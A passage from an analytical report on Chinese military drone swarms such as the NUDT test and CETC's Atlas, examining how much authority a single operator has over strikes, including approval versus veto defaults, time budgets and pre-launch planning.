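The shot list includes an operator "working" but does not describe the work. Other shots show screens with the test range, the swarm, the designated target and the view from an attacking drone. People on the ground therefore had pictures of the target, and Zhang announced the strike before it happened. The operator may have approved the strike with a click that the editors left out, or may only have watched.

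The footage is also weak evidence of how well Atlas recognises targets. CCTV showed one attempt, and a random guess among three objects would be right a third of the time. It didn't explain how the command vehicle differed from the other two, or whether the engineers had prepared the software for those objects. A contest that CETC announced years earlier was a better test. According to Ma, competing swarms had to find and hit real targets among fakes, without satellite navigation, and lost points for hitting a fake.

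The table sets out what the operator and the drones did in each demonstration, as far as these accounts describe it.

| Decision | NUDT test | Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Launching | Drones leave several vehicles; who gives the order is unknown | The system opens the launcher; whether a person confirms is unknown |
| Choosing the area | Unknown, although jammed drones can plan their own search routes | Unknown; the targets stood in a prepared strike zone |
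| Assigning tasks | Drones divide the roles among themselves | Users can set the types of drone and the launch order; drones coordinate in flight |
| Identifying the target | Unknown | The swarm |
| Approving the target | Unknown | Unknown; the engineer calls the strike autonomous |
| Recalling drones or stopping a strike | Unknown | Unknown |

Monitoring is the only activity that the accounts clearly attribute to people during the NUDT flight. For Atlas, the accounts also describe people making some choices about how to equip the swarm. An operator who sets a mission and then watches may have considerable influence or almost none, depending on how specific the mission is and whether the drones would respond if the operator changed it.

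### When the drones lose contact

Enemies will try to jam a swarm's radios, so both teams emphasise that their drones can keep working on their own. Xiang said NUDT had tested its anti-jamming algorithm under electromagnetic interference, and that affected drones could still plan their flight paths and search an area together. Tom's Hardware went a little further in its headline, describing drones that cooperate "even after losing communication with operator".

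CETC's engineers made a broader claim in a state media video quoted in *China’s Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (Hosford, 2026). They said that the drones operate without human control and that even with "zero signal" they "still know how to complete the mission together". Hosford considers this more credible because Chinese civilian companies say similar things about their own products, but that is modest support, since those companies also want to sell drones.

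"Zero signal" could mean that the drones lose the link to the operator but can still communicate with each other, so they could go on sharing discoveries and dividing tasks. It could also mean that jamming cuts the links between the drones as well. Each drone would then have to follow a rule it received before launch, such as "search the strip you were given, then fly home", or coordinate by watching its neighbours with a camera.

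The mission also matters a great deal when drones carry on after losing contact. If the twenty drones in the valley were searching, they could finish photographing their strips and bring the pictures back, and the operator would only have to wait longer for the pictures. If the operator had already approved an attack on the truck by the bridge, the drones could carry it out, but nobody could call them off if a bus pulled up. If the order was to destroy any radar truck they found, the drones would also be choosing the targets, and nobody could check their choices.

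Xiang's example, as reported by Rediff, is a search. CETC's phrase about completing the mission could also cover an attack, and Zhang had called the strike itself "autonomous". Neither team explained whether its drones hold fire when they lose contact. In the attack interface by Chen and colleagues, drones turned back if no order arrived within three seconds. A designer could apply the same rule to a jammed swarm, but an enemy could then stop every attack by jamming the swarm, which these teams are trying to prevent.

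CETC has since described this ability as mature, at least for swarms of similar drones. In an article that Liang summarised for Global Times in September 2026, the company's research institute wrote that such swarms can recover by themselves from combat losses, broken communications and interference. The institute acknowledged that mixed groups operating across air, land and sea under heavy jamming remain a challenge, and that swarms still need to get better at noticing small targets in cluttered surroundings. This second weakness would be especially worrying in a swarm that had lost its operator.

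### What "one person controls 200 drones" means

The phrase "one operator" describes how many people are at the controls for a given number of aircraft, not how much control they have. Similarly, a railway might report that one signaller handles forty trains, whether the signaller can stop any of them or only see lights on a panel.

The phrase could be true of two very different hypothetical armies. In one, the operator sends out 200 drones, which attack any vehicle that matches a stored profile. In the other, the drones search by themselves but hold fire until the operator has examined each target. Reports would then queue for the operator, as they would with twenty drones in the valley, but the wait could be much longer.

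This delay gives armies a reason to leave fewer decisions to the operator as the swarm grows. The second army could hire more operators, approve targets in batches or let the drones attack without approval. Only hiring more operators would lower the number of drones per operator. A high ratio is therefore a reason to ask how attacks are approved, but it doesn't prove that the drones attack without approval. A swarm of 200 may contain only a few armed drones, or may attack a single target that somebody chose before launch.

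DroneXL similarly interprets the NUDT test as one in which the operator sets objectives and monitors progress. If the automation failed during a mission, no human could take over 200 flight paths. The drones would also launch too quickly for an operator to attend to each one. If five Swarm I vehicles each released a drone every three seconds, as Swarm-2 does, a drone would launch every 0.6 seconds and all 200 would be airborne in about two minutes.

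The ratio also leaves out everyone who isn't at the controls. According to SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft*, Atlas needs two launch vehicles, a command vehicle, and a support vehicle for logistics and maintenance to fly 96 drones. CCTV compared the arrangement to one person flying 100 kites on a single string, but people also have to drive and load the vehicles unless those are automatic too.

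Other Chinese systems have far fewer machines per operator. At the 2026 air show in Zhuhai, the state-owned arms maker Norinco exhibited an "unmanned autonomous platoon" in which a dozen or so people control about a hundred air and ground machines, according to China Youth Daily (December 2026). That is between five and nine machines per person. The platoon's many types of equipment may explain some of the difference, since identical drones are easier to command as a group.

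Fighter pilots may manage fewer still. A Global Times column (December 2026) argues that drones will have limited autonomy for a long time and will usually need to work with crewed aircraft. It cites China's two-seat J-20S and J-16 fighters, whose back-seater can act as the drone operator. American planners had hoped that the pilot of a single-seat fighter could direct two drones, and later as many as eight, but a US Air Force general now says that the volume of data exceeds what pilots can process in real time. The newspaper has an obvious interest in praising the Chinese approach. The same newspaper group has also reported that one person can command 96 drones, while the column suggests a pilot may struggle with two. The difference may be that the pilot has to fight an air battle at the same time, and the drones may need frequent decisions as the battle changes.

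### Gestures and brain signals at the air show

The Zhuhai air show is the obvious place to look for new interfaces because it is China's largest arms exhibition and the only regular event where the public can examine Chinese military hardware closely, according to Zhao (2026), in *Combat drones to star at Zhuhai show*. The 2026 show opened on 7 December and runs until 13 December.

In coverage up to the opening day, the swarm and group systems have fairly conventional controls. Operators of the unmanned platoon use consoles in vehicles, a command terminal and vision-enhancing glasses. China Youth Daily doesn't mention operators using the glasses to give commands by gaze or gesture, so they may just be another display.

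Aerospace Times Feihong, a state-owned drone maker, planned to bring an upgraded version of Hongshan, software that connects drones, ground vehicles and boats from different manufacturers, to Airshow China 2026. Hongshan combines reconnaissance data, simulates the battlefield and uses AI to generate strike plans, according to *Upgraded China-made autonomous mission management system to debut at Airshow China 2026* (Liang, 2026). The company was to set up a command centre at the show and send orders by satellite and data link to a base in Inner Mongolia about 2,600 kilometres away.

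Song Zhongping, a military commentator quoted in the article, says the distant machines need to make their own decisions because of satellite delays. Those delays are a good reason to automate flying but a poor one to automate the choice of target. A signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel up to a geostationary satellite and back down. That could make a drone hit a tree, but it would hardly matter to an operator spending 30 seconds on a picture. The article doesn't explain whether or how a person approves the strike plans.

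The only brain-computer interface that the air force announced for its stand assesses resistance to vertigo (Yicai, October 2026) and has nothing to do with swarms. In the same month, a civilian company in nearby Zhongshan showed visitors an EEG headset that made a single drone take off, circle and land, according to the city's news site. The demonstration was at a business event for hospitals, care homes and schools.

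Northwestern Polytechnical University's brain-controlled swarm, which changed formation in front of an audience in December 2025, is still the closest public example. None of these accounts describes a weapon system that uses the swarm's interface, and none mentions gestures. For now, the gesture and brain interfaces in the Chinese research seem to be laboratory projects, while companies selling to armies offer screens and consoles.

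Some exhibits reduce the operator's role in other ways. A tracked, uncrewed launcher carries dozens of small loitering munitions, drones that circle until they find a target and then crash into it. They can search for and attack enemy targets autonomously more than ten kilometres away, according to China News Service (December 2026). Norinco also showed a humanoid robot that can act as a "proxy commander" for a group of armed robot dogs, which the company calls wolves. In the slogan for this, "one person leads many wolves", the "person" is the robot. A human commanding the humanoid would be one step further from the wolves' decisions.

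Many exhibits at Zhuhai are for export, so a place at the show doesn't mean that Chinese forces use the equipment, or want to.

### Have swarms reached ordinary units?

In October 2020 CETC released footage of a truck-mounted swarm launcher that showed a mock attack and drone pictures relayed to the operator. Janes reported that a Chinese military magazine predicted the launcher would soon enter PLA service. In April 2025, however, the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre, found no public evidence that China's swarm prototypes were fully operational with ordinary combat units.

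In the September 2026 article, CETC's own institute described China as still moving from isolated experiments and small demonstrations to systematic deployment. It warned that hundreds of drones flying together may look impressive without being effective in combat, criticised duplicated projects and hype, and called for more realistic drills. CETC has swarms to sell, so if line units were already using them routinely, it would probably have said so. At least one swarm has been put to practical civilian use, by meteorologists who observed a typhoon throughout its landfall in July.

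Footage from 2026 shows ordinary forces practising with groups of drones. Science and Technology Daily (August 2026) showed an exercise by an army combined-arms brigade. At the commander's order, several drones dived on a barrier with explosives, and a second group laid smoke to blind the defenders. The headline calls this a "swarm", but the report doesn't say whether the drones coordinated among themselves or how many people flew them. In January a navy unit used several attack drones to play the enemy in training. Morris and colleagues note that drone warfare, once practised in occasional exercises, has become part of the PLA's annual training requirements.

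The clearest view of an operator comes from an army exercise in which drones went out to meet an unidentified, uncrewed speedboat. Remote operators locked on to the boat and fired a missile at it, according to ITHome (July 2026), citing the state news agency Xinhua. People evidently took part in aiming and firing, a much more direct role than any CCTV showed in the NUDT or Atlas footage. But this was a group of remotely controlled aircraft, and the report doesn't describe one person directing them all.

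The main new evidence since April 2025 is that line units train with many drones at once. The evidence still doesn't show one person in such a unit controlling an autonomous swarm like Atlas. The PLA could have a unit that does this without having shown it, since Xinhua described the speedboat footage as the public's first look at the army's drone groups in realistic training.

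## Does the operator decide on the strike?

CCTV's footage doesn't make clear who approves an attack, but Chinese military authors have discussed the question in general terms. Chen and Stewart, writing for the China Aerospace Studies Institute in April 2025, documented three categories in that literature: a human in the loop, on the loop or outside the loop. The categories describe how much a swarm may do before a person has to act. An army could apply any of them to the same drones and ground station.

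### In, on and outside the loop

The loop is the cycle of finding a target, deciding how to respond, acting and checking the result. With a human in the loop, the cycle pauses until a person makes the decision. For example, a drone that finds a radar truck sends a picture and waits for an order.

With a human on the loop, a person supervises while the drones run most of the cycle. They divide up the valley, search it and follow the truck without needing approval. According to Chen and Stewart, a strike still requires a person to intervene. The operator so has less work than with a human in the loop, but the same power over the attack.

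When a human is outside the loop, the drones' software selects actions based on its interpretation of the commander's intent. If the order is to keep enemy radars from covering a bridge until noon, the drones could jam a radar truck, destroy it or distract its crew with decoys, without needing a person to choose among these options after launch. The software could misinterpret such an order as easily as any other one-sentence command, and the mistake could kill people.

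Chinese authors also use "on the loop" (人在环上) in a looser sense, in which the machine acts by itself and a person intervenes when necessary. In this sense, a strike goes ahead unless the operator stops it, whereas the stricter sense requires the operator's approval. An operator who looks away for a moment can therefore allow an attack by default.

"Command by intervention", a related term for how an officer directs such machines, has the same ambiguity. A unit under ordinary command acts when it receives an order. Under command by intervention, the commander gives the swarm a task, watches it work and steps in only at certain moments, perhaps to change the task, take over a drone or decide on an attack. This saves a lot of attention because the commander can leave alone the drones that are doing well. If the drones wait for approval before attacking, the commander authorises each strike,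 but if they go ahead without it, the commander can only step in to stop a strike.

Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, describes how *PLA Daily*, the PLA's official newspaper, presents the same progression from humans in the loop to humans out of it. In its account, commanders delegate limited autonomy and retain the authority to intervene. That would cover both a commander who approves every strike and one who only has the right to call a strike off, so it remains unclear whether the commander decides on each strike.

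Some of this writing probably concerns weapons that don't exist yet. CNA's *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025), an American survey of Chinese texts from 2019 to 2024, reports that China had largely lagged behind the leading powers in research on autonomous swarms and intended to speed up. An author who discusses putting the human outside the loop may be predicting it, recommending it or warning against it.

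Chinese specialists also know the foreign debate well. Zhu Qichao and Long Kun (2019), both then at NUDT, reviewed the American analyst Paul Scharre's book on autonomous weapons for a Chinese journal. They identified its central question as whether to hand life-and-death decisions on the battlefield to machines. NUDT therefore had people studying this problem several years before it flew the 200-drone swarm, but their review doesn't show how its engineers set up the controls.

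### What official promises leave undefined

*PLA Daily* regularly says that people will stay in charge. Lim reviewed more than 145,000 of its articles published between January 2018 and June 2026 and counted those that explicitly gave a human commander final authority over operations that use AI. The number rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Most of the increase reflects growing coverage, since articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same period, so the newspaper's emphasis on human authority has changed little as AI has improved.

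Lim's keyword method counted an article if it contained a phrase like "the commander decides" or one like "humans bear final responsibility", although the second can describe a person who is responsible for a strike without having decided on it. A commander who tells a swarm before launch to destroy any radar truck is responsible for the result, but has not decided to attack any particular truck. Countries in the UN talks on autonomous weapons also referred to responsibility in 2019, when they agreed that "human responsibility" for decisions on the use of force "must be retained", according to CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021).

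The newspaper's promise also concerns the commander, who may not be the operator. An army could keep the promise by having operators pass every request to an officer, which would leave the operators with no authority.

Lim treats the articles as evidence of what the PLA has publicly committed itself to, not of what its officers believe. Other evidence suggests that China's leaders have less faith in those officers. Lim cites Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, who studied thousands of procurement requests and suggest that the leaders may want AI decision tools to compensate for a weak officer corps. By August 2026, purges had left the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, with two of its seven members. None of this shows who approves a drone strike. Leaders who distrust their officers might prefer to automate the decision or insist that someone more senior make it.

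Government statements are just as broad. In March 2026 Jiang Bin, a defence ministry spokesperson, said that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control and objected to giving algorithms the power to decide life and death. Jiang was answering a question about American military AI. Xinhua's report of the remarks, *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026), does not define control. At a summit in A Coruña, Spain, a Chinese diplomat presented a concept of "human-centered military artificial intelligence". Neither China nor the United States joined the summit's declaration, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

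Presidents Trump and Xi discussed human control of military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent did not define "major" or "involved". An attack by two drones on one truck might not count as major. "Involved" covers a person who approves a strike, one who watches a countdown and one who wrote the order the day before. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

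The previous understanding covered much less but was clearer, because it identified the decision that humans must control. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). There is no equivalent understanding for conventional weapons, and Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that American policy doesn't require a human in the loop for them either.

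### What happens if the operator does nothing?

Suppose a drone has found the radar truck by the bridge. The operator's screen shows a picture, a label, a 30-second countdown, and buttons marked "attack" and "reject". The category of control depends on what the drone does if nobody presses a button, which the screen doesn't show.

| | Approval request | Veto | Intent given before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
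| What has to happen for the drone to attack | The operator presses "attack" | The countdown ends | The truck fits the order |
| How the operator can prevent the attack | By doing nothing | By pressing "reject" in time | By sending a recall, if the drone accepts one |
| If the operator is busy elsewhere | The drone waits or goes home | The drone attacks | The drone attacks |
| Operator's level of influence | Authorising a strike | Stopping a strike | At most, stopping a strike |

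A request for the operator to approve the strike fits a human in the loop, and also a human on the loop as Chen and Stewart describe it. An option to veto the strike fits the looser sense of "on the loop". Intent given before launch fits a human outside the loop, and the screen might then show the attack only to inform the operator.

The attack interface by Chen and colleagues gives the operator three seconds to approve a strike, and the drones turn back if no order arrives. A programmer could change this approval request to a veto by making the drones attack unless the operator stops them within three seconds. The screen would look the same, and the operator's training might hardly change.

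The default also determines the consequences of a mistake. If a strike needs the operator's approval, a sneeze, a missed alert or a loose electrode means a lost opportunity to attack, but if the strike goes ahead unless the operator vetoes it, the same lapse lets it through. An unreliable input device is therefore much more dangerous for a veto. If software misread one brain signal in 12, as it did in the Wuhan tests, about one rejection in 12 might not register.

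Armies still have reasons to let the operator veto strikes rather than approve each one. The operator of a defensive system may have only seconds to respond to incoming missiles, and the objects in the air are unlikely to be carrying civilians. A veto also lets an attack continue when the operator has too many requests to answer. A radio failure is harder to handle, because a drone that receives no signal cannot tell whether the operator has no objection or sent a "reject" that never arrived. Designers have to decide beforehand what the drone will do in that case.

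Rules of use can change the operator's authority without any change to the software. Suppose the screen requires approval, but standing orders tell operators to approve every target the software labels with more than 90% confidence. The recognition software then in effect makes the decision. If the orders instead require the operator to check each picture for civilians and refuse when in doubt, the operator has real authority. Punishment also influences the decision, since an operator who expects it for letting a radar escape, but not for hitting the wrong truck, has a strong incentive to approve.

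Settings may also change during a mission. A station could start by requesting approval for each strike but, once more than five targets are waiting, proceed unless the operator vetoes. The operator would then lose authority when busiest, perhaps without noticing. At a minimum, the screen should always show which rule applies, and the software should not change it without the operator's agreement.

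For these reasons, even footage of an operator pressing a button before a strike would not prove that the strike depended on the button press. An outside observer would need to know the system's settings and the standing orders. A simpler check would be to have the operator leave the console during an exercise and see whether the drones attack.

### Ten targets and one operator

A simple calculation shows why these defaults matter. Suppose ten drones, each one kilometre from a different target, propose their targets at the same moment. They fly at 30 metres a second, so they will arrive in about 33 seconds. One operator with no radio delay and no other tasks needs 6 to 9 seconds to examine each target, or 60 to 90 seconds to examine all ten in turn.

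The operator will review three to five targets before the drones arrive. If each strike needs the operator's approval, the other five to seven drones have to circle or go home. If the drones strike unless the operator vetoes it, those five to seven attack targets that nobody has looked at.

Six seconds is also very little time to examine a picture. The table shows how the budget changes with longer times, including the 30 seconds that seemed reasonable for judging a possible target in the valley.

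| Time per target | Targets judged in 33 seconds | Operators needed to judge all ten in 33 seconds | Distance at which one operator would have to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 5 | 2 | 1.8 km |
| 9 seconds | 3 | 4 | 2.7 km |
| 30 seconds | 1 | 10 | 9 km |

Starting earlier would give the operator more time, but the decisions would be older when the drones arrived. At 30 seconds per target, the operator would decide on the first target four and a half minutes before the drones arrived. A truck moving at 36 kilometres an hour would cover 2.7 kilometres in that time. The drone could follow the truck, but the operator would have judged who was near the truck at its earlier location.

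The drones could also attack one at a time. If they crossed the one-kilometre mark nine seconds apart, an operator who took nine seconds per target could judge every target, finishing 24 seconds before each strike. The attack would then last 81 seconds from the first hit to the last. Commanders may dislike this, because a swarm that arrives all at once is harder to shoot down, and surviving crews could use that time to drive away.

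Referring targets to a commander would take more time. If each conversation added ten seconds, the operator would get an answer on only one or two of the ten targets before the drones arrived. The PLA's habit of asking a superior first would therefore make a veto hard to use, because the countdown might end before the superior replied.

The operator can call off an approved strike only until shortly before impact. Suppose the operator needs two seconds to react, the radio takes one, and the drone needs two more to turn away. The operator must then see the problem at least five seconds before impact, when the drone is 150 metres from the truck. Someone who has moved on to the fourth picture will not see a bus pull up beside the first target, so an operator overseeing ten strikes can in practice stop only one or two.

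When an operator doesn't have time to review every target, the order of the queue determines which ones they see. If the software puts the most certain identifications first, the operator will confirm the easy cases and run out of time for the doubtful ones. When strikes go ahead unless the operator vetoes them, it is better to start with the targets most likely to be mistakes.

### Approving more than one target at once

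An army that wants to keep a person in charge of a large attack, but doesn't have 30 seconds for each target, can have the operator approve a group of targets, a zone or a type of target instead. Each option saves time by removing a judgment the operator could otherwise have made.

Approving a group works best when the targets belong together. Ten military trucks in a column, all visible in one picture, may need only one decision. Ten vehicles scattered across the valley have little in common except the label that software gave them. If each label is 95% likely to be right, and errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is only 60%. If exactly one is wrong, an operator who opens three pictures and approves the rest unseen has a 30% chance of finding it. A good screen would at least show all ten pictures and let the operator remove one from the group. Without that option, an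 operator who finds a mistake must either approve it or abandon nine justified attacks.

The operator cannot control what later enters a pre-set zone. A commander might draw one around a road that only military vehicles used yesterday, but if villagers flee along it this morning, they will be inside the zone too. Zones are more suitable at sea or around an airfield than on a public road, because fewer civilians are likely to enter.

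A zone that forbids attacks, such as one over the village, prevents strikes there whether or not the operator is paying attention, and it doesn't authorise strikes anywhere else. Such limits are useful with any of the three categories of control, provided the drone estimates the target's position accurately enough to keep to them.

An operator who approves a type of target, such as "any radar truck", no longer judges each identification or what is near the target. In the earlier example, the software mistakes 5% of ordinary trucks for radar trucks, so prior approval would lead on average to attacks on about five ordinary trucks in the valley as well as two radar trucks. An operator who examined each flag could stop some of those mistakes. Identification by radio signal may be more reliable, since ordinary trucks don't transmit like radars, but it can't show whether a radar is parked next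 to a clinic.

Combining a type with a zone reduces the harm. If the order covers only a quarter of the valley, with one radar truck and 24 ordinary ones, the expected number of wrong attacks falls from 4.9 to 1.2. But more than half of the attacks would still be mistakes, because the smaller area doesn't make the software better at recognising trucks. Time limits also help. If 20 ordinary trucks an hour drive into the zone, a three-hour order adds about three wrong attacks, while a 15-minute order adds one every four missions. A cap on the number of attacks would make the worst case clear to the person who signs the order.

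### Is planning a form of control?

Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, argue that it is already far too late for the human decision when an AI system asks a person to approve or veto a specific strike. The time budget partly supports them. By the time the request appears, software has chosen where to search, what to report and which picture to show, and someone with six seconds to respond can do little except agree.

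A commander can do much more before launch than after it. With a day to prepare, staff can compare photographs from several dates, consult a lawyer, look for schools and clinics, and choose an hour when the road is usually empty. They can limit the swarm to one place, one type of target and a few attacks, and keep a radio channel open for a recall. Armies have long fired missiles at targets that nobody watches during the flight, and few people would say the officer who chose the target had no control over the attack.

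The comparison with missiles is convincing when the plan names a specific target. If the commander studied the evidence about a bunker and ordered its destruction, a person judged that attack. The judgement can go out of date, but a bunker doesn't move, and a recall can deal with some late changes. When the plan names only a type of target, such as any radar truck in the valley, software identifies a particular vehicle as a radar truck, and nobody weighs the value of destroying it against the likely harm to people nearby. An attack that could be justified while the truck stands alone could become indefensible once a full bus stops beside it.

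Supporters of planning can reply that limits will exclude most such cases, and that a six-second glance allows little judgement. The second point is fair, but it is as much a reason to use more operators or attack more slowly as to stop asking the operator. A recall helps only if somebody learns about the bus, so a commander who relies on recall needs people watching the targets, which is the work that planning was supposed to save.

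Planning can also become as superficial as pressing a button. In *Losing the Loop* (2026), Annett and Giordano themselves warn that autonomy can erode the integrity of the decision loop as AI systems move from analysing information to directing action. If software drafts the strike plan, as the Hongshan system shown at Zhuhai reportedly does, a commander who has to sign thirty plans in one night may check each one no more carefully than an operator checks a picture.

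A planner also depends more on other people's honesty. To set sensible limits, the commander must know how often the swarm misidentifies vehicles, and that figure comes from trials and exercises. Lim reports that the Central Military Commission warned against "fabricated training results" in disciplinary rules issued at the end of 2025. If a unit reported an error rate of 1% when the true rate was 5%, the commander would expect about one wrong attack in the valley and get five. Lim considers sensor-based targeting systems less exposed to false reporting than planning tools that rely on units' reports about themselves. This is a good reason to have someone watch the live picture even when the plan is careful.

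An experiment could settle part of this dispute. An army could fly an unarmed swarm under planned limits, record every attack it would have made, and give experienced officers plenty of time to review the evidence. The limits would be a good substitute for the officers' judgement if they would have refused one attack in a thousand, but a poor one if they would have refused one in ten. The officers should also see what the drones' cameras missed, or they would miss the same things as the software.

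Some people believe on principle that a human being should judge every attack, and no refusal rate would satisfy them. The organisation Article 36, which demands a fresh human judgement before each attack, comes close to this position. For people who hold it, the officers' verdict comes too late, because no one made the decision before the attack. Others care mainly about how many people the swarm wrongly kills, and they would accept planned limits that led to fewer such deaths than a hurried operator would.

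Even when planning is good enough, control belongs to the commander, and an operator who cannot refuse a target or recall a drone has no influence over the strike.
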